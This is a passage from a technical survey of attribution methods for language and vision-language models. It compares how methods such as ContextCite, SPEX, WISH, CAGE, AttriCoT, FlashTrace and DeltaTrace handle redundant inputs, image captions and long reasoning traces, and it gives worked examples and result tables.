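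Shapley values divide the credit between the two passages. ContextCite does too, because a quarter of its runs remove both. With more than two copies, the two methods give different scores. The table assumes a target score of 1 if at least one copy is present and 0 otherwise.

| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each | Linear surrogate with random halves, each | Expected runs out of 32 with no copy |
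|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

With ten copies of the fact, almost every ContextCite run would include at least one, so LASSO would probably set all ten weights to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list repeated information as a likely point of failure. They suggest holding back a few runs and calculating the LDS on them, but this wouldn't help with ten copies, because almost all the held-back runs would include one too.

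*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) reports a November 2026 audit that tested redundancy directly. The audited models return a probability for each allowed answer, such as "immediate" or "urgent" for a medical note, rather than text. Delaunay added rules of the form "if the note mentions either of these code words, classify it as immediate", so the words that mattered were known in advance. The units were single words, not passages. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were real code words, pooled over six models.

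| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | Kernel SHAP, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words is enough | 64% | 74% | 97% to 99% |
| Any of three words is enough | 66% | 49% | 97% to 99% |
| Both words are necessary | 96% to 97% | 96% to 97% | 96% to 97% |

Part of the problem with redundant words is saturation. When a probability is close to 1, removing one of two good cues hardly changes it. In Delaunay's illustration, removing a cue lowers the probability from 0.989 to 0.943. The log probability falls by only 0.05, but the log-odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8. For answers with a probability near 1, leave-one-out on log-odds would therefore preserve some of the signal that is lost with the usual log probability.

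One of the medical notes described sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and the model gave "immediate" a probability of 0.987. Leaving out any single word changed this probability by less than 0.01. Leave-one-out put "glasses", "arrived" and "insistence" among its top five words. Kernel SHAP ranked "slurred" first and included "sudden" and "droop", but it ranked "ambulance" second, which came from a sentence meant to be a distraction.

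Calculating Shapley values for hundreds of passages takes many model runs. Delaunay used up to 512 on short notes. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids these runs by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. It stores every token in the document with an embedding of the words before it. To explain a token in the answer, the method finds the stored contexts most similar to that token's own context, and the tokens stored with them vote on what comes next. The time needed to compute exact Shapley values for this vote grows only with the square of the number of tokens. If two passages contain the same fact in similar wording, both can vote for it and share the credit.

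Xiao and colleagues report 11% to 23% higher accuracy than earlier methods on two benchmarks of token-level attribution. But the Shapley values are exact only for the vote. The method never removes a passage and re-scores the answer, so it could attribute the answer to a passage that closely resembles it even if the language model didn't use that passage.

### Estimating the joint effect

Dividing the credit equally has a cost of its own. Two passages also get 1/2 each if the answer needs both of them, as with the two words of "not bad". A reader who sees two equal scores can't tell whether one passage is a spare or whether both are essential. The difference appears when the target score includes a term for the pair. Let s be +1 for a passage that is present and −1 for one that is missing:

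Either is enough: 3/4 + s₁/4 + s₂/4 − s₁s₂/4

Both are needed: 1/4 + s₁/4 + s₂/4 + s₁s₂/4

The single-passage terms are identical in both cases, so a method that reports only those terms cannot distinguish redundant passages from passages that work together. The pair term is negative in the first case and positive in the second.

For a known pair, four runs are enough to find the sign. The user scores the answer with both passages, with each one alone and with neither, and calculates

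v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)

This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either passage is enough and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 if both are needed. In Delaunay's audit, the sign was right in 98% to 100% of cases when the true pair was known. To find the pair, Delaunay took the five highest-ranked words and ran all 32 combinations. Log-odds recovered 98% of the two-word "either" rules, compared with 88% for probabilities. For "both" rules, probabilities recovered 100% and log-odds 91%.

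The same approach should work for passages. Using 32 runs for ContextCite and then testing all 32 combinations of its top five passages would take 64 runs. This would still miss any pair of passages that the first stage did not rank highly.

Searching for pairs without such a shortlist is much harder. A thousand units form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing each combination by assuming that only a few have a noticeable effect. It writes the target score as a sum of terms like those above, called a Fourier expansion, and looks for the few large ones with techniques from channel coding, the theory of correcting errors in transmitted messages.

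In a simplified version, suppose that passages C and D are always both present or both missing in one batch of runs, so the user sees only the sum of their terms. In another batch, C is paired with E instead. If most terms are zero, many of these sums contain just one large term, and comparing batches shows which one it is. The user can then subtract it from the other sums that include it, which may leave another large term on its own.

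SPEX needs no access to the model's internals. Kang and colleagues report that it handles more than 1,000 units and that its results were more faithful than those of other methods on three datasets, including HotpotQA. They also warn that it can fail if there are many large terms, and that it may still need too many runs for many uses. A successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), needs about a tenth as many runs for similar faithfulness, according to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026). That paper also notes that the HotpotQA evaluation compared SPEX's results with a flat list of facts that people had marked as relevant. Such a list can't confirm whether SPEX correctly identified which facts replace each other and which work together.

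The table compares the methods on a single answer.

| Method | Access | Runs | Two passages that are each enough | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probabilities | One per passage, plus one | Both near zero | Weak on redundant words in Delaunay's audit |
| Fast leave-one-out | Control of the model's software, or a smaller related model | Over 300 times less computation at best | Both near zero | Three question sets, judged against exact leave-one-out by Liu and colleagues |
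| Sketching | Gradients | Depends on the precision, not the document's length | Both near zero | A proof, and one prompt with 12 passages |
| ContextCite | Probabilities | 32 to 256 | Credit shared, but lost with many copies | Three datasets with up to 1,000 examples each |
| Kernel SHAP | Probabilities | Up to 512 in the audit | Credit shared | 97% to 99% on redundant words |
| TokenShapley | The answer's text and an embedding model | None | Credit shared, within a stand-in model | Benchmarks of token-level attribution |
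| SPEX | Outputs | Fewer than testing every combination, but often still too many | Negative joint effect | Three datasets |

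## Captions: which parts of an image produced which words

Suppose a vision-language model, which reads pictures and writes text, captions a photograph "A woman with the number 6 on her vest leads a horse." A single map for the whole caption would probably highlight the woman and the horse. It wouldn't show where "6" came from, and the patch with the number might score close to zero, because the caption means nearly the same thing without the number. A separate map for each word would show where "6" came from, but that would take 12 maps, including some for words such as "the" and "on", which may depend more on grammar than on the picture.

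### One map for the whole caption

Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors*, chose the single map, because a caption's meaning also depends on how its words combine. Their method hides regions of the picture and has the model write a new caption each time. The target score is the embedding similarity between the new caption and the original, as with summaries, and Kernel SHAP divides it among the regions. (The paper calls the score a distance, but its maps give supporting regions positive scores, which fits a similarity.)

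A fixed grid cuts through objects, so the method takes its regions from the captioning model's vision encoder. The encoder's last layer holds a set of feature values for each position in the image. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates these values with k patterns, each with a heat map of where it is active. The method enlarges each heat map and applies a cut-off to turn it into a region. One extra region covers the rest of the image. In an image of someone drinking, three regions matched the face, the glass and the shirt, but several others followed the image's edges and corners.

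In its last step, the method multiplies each region's Shapley value by that region's heat map. The result looks more detailed than the perturbations can justify, because they only tested whole regions.

This method works best with convolutional encoders. With encoders that return overlapping boxes around objects, a single region can cover most of the picture. An outside segmentation model can supply the regions instead, which makes the method fully model-agnostic, but the regions may no longer match what the captioning model's encoder distinguishes.

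Ten patterns and the leftover region make 11 units, which have 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations. Cafagna and colleagues allowed 2,048 runs, enough to compute exact Shapley values. The same number of runs gave unreliable maps for a 16 by 16 grid, which has 256 units. A user can make a separate map for every word from the same 2,048 images, because re-scoring the original caption on each image gives the probability of every word at once. Cafagna and colleagues argue instead that a single map saves computation, because separate maps need a new SHAP calculation for every word.

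They compared 11 of their regions with a grid of 12 cells, using short answers to questions about 40 images. Fourteen AI researchers rated the explanations from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Quality | Semantic regions | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 2.18 | 2.46 |
| Satisfaction | 2.32 | 2.51 |
| Completeness | 2.50 | 2.48 |

The differences are small, and the raters didn't agree much with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement). In about 10% of cases, the explanations from the two kinds of region partly conflicted. For the answer "on a dirty road", the semantic regions had positive scores for the road and negative ones for the people and animals, while some grid cells had the reverse. A deletion test might have shown which map was right, but ratings can't.

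### Separating picture words from filler

Methods that explain single words usually look inside the model. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, published in March, use the model's attention heads, which control how much the next word draws on each image patch and each earlier word. They calculate how the score of the chosen word would change if a head gave slightly more attention to each patch or word. Each head then gets the weight

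w = max( 0, largest image gradient − largest text gradient )

The method excludes any head whose strongest effect comes from the text. The map for the word is the weighted sum of the image gradients from the remaining heads, across all layers. Using the largest gradient instead of the average keeps a small object, such as a tennis ball, from being outweighed by a large one, such as the sky.

DEX-AR makes the same comparison once more for each token, this time taking the largest gradients across all heads and layers. The result, δₜ, is the token's weight in the map for the whole sentence:

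E = Σ δₜ · Eₜ

where Eₜ is the map for token t. In one example, the model splits "suitcase" into "suit" and "case". The map for "suit" highlights a pile of suitcases, while "case" gets no weight because it follows from "suit".

To test the filter, Bousselham and colleagues built artificial answers such as "I see a bus as well as a car". They measured the signal-to-noise ratio between the attribution for object words and for filler words. The ratio was 9.2 without filtering, 16.8 with the head weights, 89.3 with the token weights and 96.1 with both. The test assumes that the image has no influence on the filler words.

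Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, published in November, found evidence against that assumption. Their method first estimates how much a word's score would fall if a head could no longer attend to the image patches that support the word:

score = Σ Aⱼ · (Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ Aⱼ)

Aⱼ is the head's attention to patch j, Gⱼ is the gradient for that patch, and Ḡ is the attention-weighted average gradient over all patches and words. Both sums run over the supporting patches, where Gⱼ is above Ḡ.

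Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to a sheep, with a gradient of 3, and 60% to earlier words, with a gradient of 0.5. The attention-weighted average gradient is 1.5, so the sheep's score is 0.4 × (3 − 1.5) / 0.6 = 1. If the earlier words also had a gradient of 3, the score would be 0, because attention to the text would support the word just as well as attention to the sheep.

WISH ranks the heads by this score and keeps those ranked above the point where the scores level off. For the word "sheep" in one caption, it kept 71 of 1,024 heads. It smooths the gradient maps of the heads it kept and combines them with a weighted median, so one unusual head can't dominate.

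The researchers then blocked the selected heads from the image. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, this lowered the average log probability of object words by 0.21 to 0.88, depending on the model, so a typical word kept between 41% and 81% of its original probability. Blocking the same number of random heads changed the log probability by at most 0.04. The selected heads matter, but information from the image can still reach a word through other heads or through earlier words, which already carry some of that information.

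Wahba and colleagues' map for the "a" in "a horse" already highlights the horse. They tested this on 2,984 nouns from captions by six models. Hiding the area highlighted for a noun's own function word lowered the noun's log probability by 0.52 more, on average, than hiding the areas for other function words in the caption. The test included numerals such as "three", which obviously depend on the picture, but each of the four types of function word counted equally. A filter that discards articles may therefore discard visual evidence.

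WISH scales each token's map to add up to 1 and then adds the maps, so "a" counts as much as "horse". DEX-AR's combined map gives more weight to words with strong image gradients. Both methods rescale the maps before adding them, so neither sum is an attribution for the log probability of the whole caption.

### Deletion and insertion with perplexity

Both papers test their maps by re-scoring a fixed text while changing the picture. Bousselham and colleagues measure the model's perplexity, exp(−a), where a is the average log probability of the text's tokens. If every token has probability 1/2, the perplexity is 2. For the deletion test, they replace up to 90% of the pixels with the dataset's average colour and divide each new perplexity by the original. If hiding the horse raises the perplexity from 2 to 6, the ratio is 3. Since perplexity rises as the text becomes less probable, a larger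 area under the curve is better for deletion and a smaller one is better for insertion.

On ImageNet, where the text is the name of the object in the photograph, DEX-AR had the largest deletion area for all four models tested. For BakLLaVA, it scored 18.1, against 13.5 for Integrated Gradients and 6.4 for RISE, the only method compared that doesn't need the model's internals. RISE took 11.8 seconds per image, compared with 0.7 for DEX-AR.

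The results for VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, are much less informative. With LLaVA-1.5, all eight methods scored between 0.88 and 0.93. The curve is 0.9 wide, so even the best score means an average ratio of about 1.03. Hiding the supposedly important pixels hardly changed how probable the answers were, perhaps because the model could guess many of the answers from the question. But Wahba and colleagues asked the same model for answers of a single word or phrase, and found that deletion with DEX-AR's maps typically raised the perplexity by a factor of at least 1.5. The prompt's wording may explain much of the difference.

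Wahba and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio and ran both tests on six models and four datasets, for 48 comparisons. In 40 of them, WISH beat both DEX-AR and TAM, an earlier method that reads the model's final layer. The table lists the other eight.

| Test | Model | WISH | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, deletion | GLM-4.6V | 0.68 | DEX-AR, 0.82 |
| ImageNet, deletion | BakLLaVA | 2.14 | DEX-AR, 2.23 |
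| ImageNet, deletion | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 1.96 | DEX-AR, 2.04 |
| ImageNet, insertion | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.16 | TAM, 0.14 |
| VQAv2, deletion | GLM-4.6V | 1.11 | DEX-AR, 1.24 |
| VQAv2, insertion | GLM-4.6V | 0.72 | DEX-AR, 0.65 |
| COCO captions, deletion | GLM-4.6V | 0.93 | DEX-AR, 0.96 |
| COCO captions, insertion | GLM-4.6V | 0.72 | DEX-AR, 0.72 |

Six of the seven losses came from tests in which the researchers supplied the text, and most were narrow. WISH won all 12 comparisons on PASCAL VOC, where it explained object words in the models' own captions. The count of 40 leaves out four older methods in the same experiment. Including them would turn one of WISH's wins into a loss and another into a tie, at least in the rounded results.

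They also compared WISH with EAGLE, a black-box method that searches for patches that raise a word's probability when kept and lower it when removed. On 150 images, EAGLE had better insertion scores for all six models, while WISH had better deletion scores for five. EAGLE needed about 4,100 runs for each word and took around three minutes or more, while WISH took less than a tenth of a second. For someone with access to the model's internals, EAGLE's better insertion scores hardly justify the extra time.

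### Repainting regions and asking again

Replacing parts of an image with an average colour or a blur looks unnatural. In *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026) instead repaint regions with an image generator. They study answers to questions about pictures, not captions, and aim to produce labels for training other models.

A segmentation model first divides the picture into about seven regions. The method repaints one region at a time, runs a vision-language model on the question repeatedly, and measures how much less often the model answers correctly. It selects the region whose repainting causes the largest drop and leaves that region repainted while testing the others. The search stops when no remaining region has a large enough effect.

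Two models, Qwen3-VL 32B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B, go through this process separately, and the label is the area that both select. The method then repaints that area and checks that both models' support for the correct answer falls. It takes about 47 model calls per image and needs only text from the two models.

The method labelled 2,019 of 5,000 samples from NaturalBench, a set of difficult questions about pictures, and 1,055 of 3,000 images from SeedBench. Where a label is missing, the models may still have used the picture but relied on different regions, or on redundant ones. When Jojic and colleagues used five models and a majority vote on 100 samples, the number of labels rose from 45 to 71.

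The repainting also changes what a label means. Given the question, a model lists things that would make the correct answer false, and the image generator tries to paint them. If the question is how many horses there are, the generator can add a horse to an empty field, and the method may then label the field as important. The field is correctly identified as a place where a change could alter the answer, but it is a strange explanation for the original count given by the model being explained. When the question is whether an object casts a shadow, the label sometimes covers only the object.

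Training on the labels raised a model's accuracy on new NaturalBench questions from 82.3% to 85.8% in one set-up, but by only 0.2 percentage points in another.

### Words the model could have guessed

A user with probability access can measure how much a word depends on the picture by re-scoring it with a blank one:

image effect = log p(word | earlier words, image) − log p(word | earlier words, blank image)

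Suppose "horse" has a probability of 0.95 with the photograph and 0.30 with a blank rectangle in its place. The effect, measured as the difference in natural log probability, is 1.15. If "case" after "suit" has probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, the effect is 0.01, so the model could have written "case" without the photograph. However, a blank rectangle is still a picture, and it may itself make "horse" less likely. Averaging over unrelated photographs instead would probably give a fairer comparison.

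Re-scoring keeps "suit" in place, so it misses the picture's indirect effect on "case" through "suit". To include that effect, the user has to let the model write new captions and check whether "suitcase" still appears. The 2,048 captions from Cafagna and colleagues' method would be enough for such a map of any word.

The internal methods don't provide a comparable number. DEX-AR gives a token zero weight if the strongest text gradient is larger than the strongest image gradient, so a word that needs both the text and the image could also get zero weight. WISH rescales each finished map to run from 0 to 1, so a word that depends only weakly on the image can have as bright a map as one that depends on it completely.

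Internal methods can detect visual evidence that a removal test misses. If the image and the earlier words are each enough to predict "horse", blanking the image barely changes the prediction, even though the model may have used the horse's pixels. Gradients, which are an internal method, may still highlight those pixels.

Internal maps can also suggest where a mistake came from. LLaVA-1.5 described a pie tin with a knife in it, but the picture showed scissors. WISH's map for "knife" highlighted the scissors, so the model probably mistook them for a knife rather than just guessing a word that goes with pies. Repainting the scissors and re-scoring "knife" would test this in two runs.

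## Reasoning traces: when the model's output becomes its input

Suppose a language model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir." The words "Le chien est" make a masculine adjective likely, so they help the model predict "noir". But the meaning of "noir" comes from "black". Nguyen (2026) uses this example in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* to show that the same method can give different maps for the same translation, depending on which relationship the user wants to explain.

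The problem is larger for models that write a reasoning trace before answering. This intermediate text can run to thousands of tokens, and each token the model outputs becomes part of the input for every later token.

### Five choices to state

Nguyen argues that anyone who publishes an attribution should state five things:

- The score, such as the probability of a token or its logit (the raw number that the model converts into a probability).
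- What stays fixed while the method varies the rest of the input.
- The output to explain, which could be one token, a phrase or the whole response.
- The generation process. Most language models write from left to right, but some refine a whole text in stages, and a user may then want to know which stage settled on "Paris".
- The eligible units, which are the ones that can receive a score.

For "noir", three sensible combinations are:

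| Question | Eligible units | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict "noir"? | The prompt and "Le chien est" | Nothing |
| Which prompt words explain "noir", given the text before it? | The prompt | "Le chien est" |
| Which prompt words explain the whole translation? | The prompt | The whole translation |

In Nguyen's example, most of the attribution goes to "Le chien est" in the first row and to "black" in the second. Text held fixed stays in the input, so it still affects the prediction, but the method doesn't vary or score it.

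Reading a map for the first question as if it were a map for the second is a mistake that Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a summary contains a false statement, and attribution for that statement falls mostly on the summary's preceding words. A user might conclude that the source document had little to do with the error. To check this, the user should hold the earlier part of the summary fixed and score only the document. The two maps also suggest different repairs, since the first points to how the model continues its own text and the second to a passage in the document.

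Leave-one-out gives a prompt word the same score in the first two rows of the table, because it keeps everything else present. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give the word different scores, because they also measure its effect when other eligible units are partly or completely missing, and in the first row those units include "Le chien est".

### Scores for 120 short answers

Nguyen measured these differences by applying Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 questions from the public Natural Questions dataset. Answers had at most 16 tokens. When every token was eligible for attribution, the generated prefix received 29% of the absolute attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt, which holds general instructions, 10%. The other 36% went to the chat's formatting tokens, especially the one that marks the start of the text, which tends to receive a lot of attention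 even though it carries no content.

Several choices also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens:

| Change | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix eligible or held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit or log probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising because a token's probability and its log probability always rise and fall together. At any single input, their gradients also rank the units identically, since the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log probability multiplied by the probability. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path on which the probability changes, so using the probability instead of its log gives more weight to the parts of the path where the token is likely.

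The scores from Integrated Gradients should add up to the difference between the model's score for the real input and its score for the baseline. This property, called completeness, failed badly here. The median gap was 121% of that difference with 50 steps along the path and 47% with 200. The gap came mostly from the design of the model, OLMoE, a mixture of experts that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Along the path, the model can switch abruptly from one sub-network to another, and gradients don't capture these jumps. When Nguyen kept the original selection of sub-networks along the whole path, the gap at 200 steps fell to 17%.

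The rankings were still useful. Removing tokens in the order of their scores lowered the target score faster than random removal for 91% of the generated tokens, and the insertion test gave a similar result for 78%. The completeness gap correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion). Failing the completeness axiom was therefore a poor reason to reject these rankings, although random removal is an easy standard to beat and the results come from one method on one small model.

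### Following influence through the trace

Holding the prefix fixed prevents the self-attribution fallacy but misses the prompt's indirect influence through the prefix. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduced CAGE to recover this influence.

CAGE first uses an ordinary attribution method to score every generated sentence against all the text before it. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so the shares of each sentence's sources add up to 1. Suppose an answer draws 0.1 from each of two prompt units and 0.8 from a reasoning step, and the step draws 0.9 from the first unit and 0.1 from the second.

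| Prompt unit | Direct share of the answer | Share through the reasoning step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.18 |

The direct shares suggest a tie, but the totals differ by more than a factor of four. For longer traces, CAGE multiplies the shares along every path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the paths. If A is the table of direct shares, the total is

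A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The sum has a limited number of terms because influence only runs forward through the text.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods, including leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients. They compared it with the usual approach, which adds up the direct scores and ignores the generated text. They used MoreHopQA, whose questions require several facts, and a dataset in which the model must list some of the facts in its prompt. With two models and two versions of the deletion test, this made 40 comparisons. CAGE did better in all 40, by 11% on average. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on maths word problems, by 16% on average.

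The 40 results are not fully independent, because both versions of the test use the same removals. Some wins were also tiny. On the fact-listing task, one deletion score improved only from 0.185 to 0.184, while leave-one-out on MoreHopQA improved from 0.305 to 0.230 for the same model.

The paper's headline figure, an average gain of up to 40%, comes from a different measure. For the maths problems, Walker and Ewetz counted how many of the original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons. This measure assumes that every sentence matters about equally, so a faithful map could score badly if one sentence mattered much more. The distractors were also easy to recognise because each one read "Unrelated sentence."

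### What multiplying the shares assumes

The calculation 0.8 × 0.9 assumes that the answer uses the same part of the reasoning step that came from the first prompt unit. Suppose one prompt sentence lists the ticket prices for five people and another gives the time a show starts. The reasoning step repeats both, and the answer gives only the time. Most of the step's tokens come from the price list, so the list might get 0.9 of the step's attribution and, through it, 0.72 of the answer's, even though the answer doesn't depend on the prices. Using words as units would help separate the two facts, but it would take much more computation.

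Making the shares add up to 1 also discards the size of the effects. If removing one sentence lowers a step's log probability by 2 and removing another lowers it by 1, their shares are 2/3 and 1/3. Drops of 0.02 and 0.01 would give the same shares. A filler sentence such as "Let me check this" therefore passes on as much total influence as a calculation does. Knowledge from training gets no share, so the prompt gets full credit for an answer the model might have known anyway.

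Setting negative scores to zero is another simplification, because a prompt sentence that made a reasoning step less likely disappears from the graph. Walker and Ewetz defend both this rule and the rescaling because, without them, values can grow very large or flip sign as they pass through the graph. In a test of leave-one-out on 100 MoreHopQA questions, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.186 with both rules, 0.212 without the rescaling and 0.214 with neither. But for a method that combines attention and gradients, the score was slightly better without the rescaling (0.346) than with it (0.351). Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a structured abstraction, not as a description of the model's internal computation.

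CAGE itself needs no access to the model beyond what the underlying method requires. With leave-one-out, this means the probabilities of a fixed text.

### Scoring every step against every earlier step

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study the direct links in more detail. Their method, AttriCoT, keeps one particular trace fixed and models the average log probability of each unit in it as

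S(yₜ) = γₜ + Σ αₛₜ · xₛ + Σ βᵣₜ · yᵣ

Here xₛ is 1 if prompt unit s is present and 0 if it is missing, and yᵣ is defined the same way for each earlier response unit r. The coefficients α and β are the attributions, and γₜ is a constant.

By default, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time and uses the same runs to explain every step. A five-sentence question and a 60-sentence response have 300 links from the question to the response and 1,770 links within the response. AttriCoT scores all 2,070 with 66 runs, including one for the original text. If the fit has no penalty for large coefficients, each coefficient is the leave-one-out score.

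AttriCoT therefore shares leave-one-out's weakness with redundant units, which matters because reasoning traces often repeat intermediate results. An extended version doubles the number of runs and uses the extra ones to remove random pairs of units. But 65 units form 2,080 pairs, so any particular pair would have only about a 3% chance of being tested in 65 extra runs.

Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks each sentence and measures how predictions for later tokens change. They also asked language models to rank the units directly. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, where higher is better. "DS" marks models trained to imitate a DeepSeek reasoning model.

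| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| AttriCoT with twice as many runs | 232 | 219 | 140 | 168 |
| Thought Anchors, better version | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Best ranking by a language model | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |

AttriCoT beat the better version of Thought Anchors by 3% to 19%, except on logic puzzles with Qwen3-8B, where Thought Anchors was marginally ahead. The comparison somewhat favours AttriCoT, because the test measures the fall in log probability, the same quantity AttriCoT uses for its scores, while Thought Anchors uses changes in the probabilities of all possible tokens. The extra runs added less than 1%, so most users can do without them.

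The scores also show that the early steps of a trace relied heavily on the question. This reliance fell over roughly the first 20% to 40% of the response, then rose to another peak between 50% and 80%. The second peak came later for harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models were returning to the question to check an answer they had reached, but they have not yet tested this explanation.

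AttriCoT's coefficients can't simply be multiplied along paths, as CAGE does with its shares, because each equation takes the presence or absence of earlier steps as input but gives a log probability as output. If removing a prompt sentence lowers a step's log probability by 1, that doesn't determine whether the step is present, which is the input the next equation requires. CAGE avoids this mismatch by rescaling everything into shares, which is why its assumptions matter so much.

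AttriCoT needs only the log probabilities of a supplied text, so it is model-agnostic. The user must have the full trace and be able to submit edited versions of it.

### Traces with thousands of tokens

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much attribution goes to long reasoning traces. They asked Qwen-3 8B to find several linked facts in a long text, then attributed its correct answers with AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. As the traces grew longer, their share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of relevant prompt tokens among the top 10% by attribution fell from 26% to below 10%, even though the ranking excluded the trace.

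Most internal methods explain one token at a time, so following influence back through every token of a 5,000-token reasoning trace takes 5,000 attributions over the whole context. According to Pan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients can take more than ten hours for a response of this length. Their method, FlashTrace, explains a whole span of tokens in one pass.

It relies on a simple property of attention. In each attention head, the contribution of source token j to target token i is αᵢⱼ · vⱼ. The attention weight αᵢⱼ is a single number, and the long vector vⱼ depends only on the source. For a span of targets, the total is therefore

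Z = vⱼ · Σ αᵢⱼ

If three target tokens pay attention of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to the same source, FlashTrace adds these to get 0.6 and processes the vector once instead of three times. It then compares Z with Y, the sum of the target tokens' internal vectors:

score = max( 0, ‖Y‖ − ‖Y − Z‖ )

The bars mean the sum of the absolute values of the entries. If Y is (4, −2) and Z is (1, −1), removing Z reduces the size from 6 to 4, so the score is 2. If Z is (−1, 1), removing it increases the size, so the score is 0.

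Summing the targets can cause the same cancellation as summing pixels. Suppose two target tokens have the vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and a source contributes (1, 0) to each. Scored separately, the source gets 1 for the first target and 0 for the second. But the targets sum to (0, 2) and the contributions to (2, 0), so the source's combined score is 0.

FlashTrace first explains the answer. It then explains the trace, weighting each reasoning token by its score from the first pass, and adds the results:

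prompt score = direct score + ρ · score from the second pass

Here ρ is the share of first-pass attribution that fell on the trace. Suppose ρ is 0.8, and the second pass assigns half of its attribution to the prompt and half to earlier reasoning. The prompt then receives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 of the total, and the other 0.4 stays in the trace. More passes would move more of that 0.4 to the prompt, but Pan and colleagues found one extra pass sufficient for their main experiments.

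For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest rival, Information Flow Routes, took over 38 minutes. FlashTrace was somewhat less accurate than tracing every reasoning token separately. On MoreHopQA, its deletion score was 0.128, compared with 0.116 for separate tracing, where lower is better. Separate tracing took 11.2 seconds per example, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace, but it may be the better choice for short traces.

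FlashTrace generally did better than existing methods, but the margin varied widely. On a task that requires following chains of variables, such as "X = 5, Y = X", it ranked 70% of the relevant tokens in the top 10%, compared with 21% for AttnLRP. On the MATH dataset, its deletion score was 0.348, barely better than 0.354 for Information Flow Routes.

FlashTrace needs the model's attention weights and internal vectors. Pan and colleagues point out that its scores measure how much of a token's representation reaches the target, which is not the same as a causal effect.

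### Scores that can be negative

A prompt can contain words that make a response less likely, and both CAGE and FlashTrace set such effects to zero. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, published in October, keep the sign. They calculate the log probability F of a fixed response twice, first with the original prompt and then with all the tokens of interest masked. The difference is divided among those tokens:

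Σ Aᵢ = F(original) − F(masked)

Token i supports the response if Aᵢ is positive and opposes it if Aᵢ is negative. The contribution of a name, sentence or passage is the sum of its tokens' scores.

An ordinary gradient can't divide a large change exactly. If an operation squares its input, and the input rises from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8, but the slope at 3 is 6, which would predict a rise of 6 × 2 = 12. DeltaTrace uses the average slope between the two runs, 8/2 = 4, which accounts for the change exactly. It does this for every operation in the model and passes the slopes backwards to the input.

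When an operation multiplies two changing values, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, so the product rises by 1.6. Each factor's share is its change times the other factor's average, which gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the weight and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for the value. For a single multiplication, these shares are the Shapley values. Chaining such splits through a whole network doesn't generally produce the Shapley values of the prompt tokens, although the scores still add up correctly.

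The table compares DeltaTrace with FlashTrace on Qwen3-8B. Recall is the share of relevant tokens that each method ranked within a fixed budget, which was 10% of the text for the retrieval tasks. For HotpotQA, recall is the share of questions for which the method found every supporting fact. Lower deletion scores are better.

| Task | Recall, FlashTrace | Recall, DeltaTrace | Deletion, FlashTrace | Deletion, DeltaTrace |
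|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve 2 keys | 46% | 67% | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Retrieve 4 keys | 40% | 47% | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| Retrieve 8 keys | 8% | 14% | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Retrieve 2 values of one key | 53% | 78% | 0.069 | 0.060 |
| Retrieve 4 values of one key | 49% | 57% | 0.070 | 0.059 |
| Retrieve 8 values of one key | 20% | 25% | 0.183 | 0.116 |
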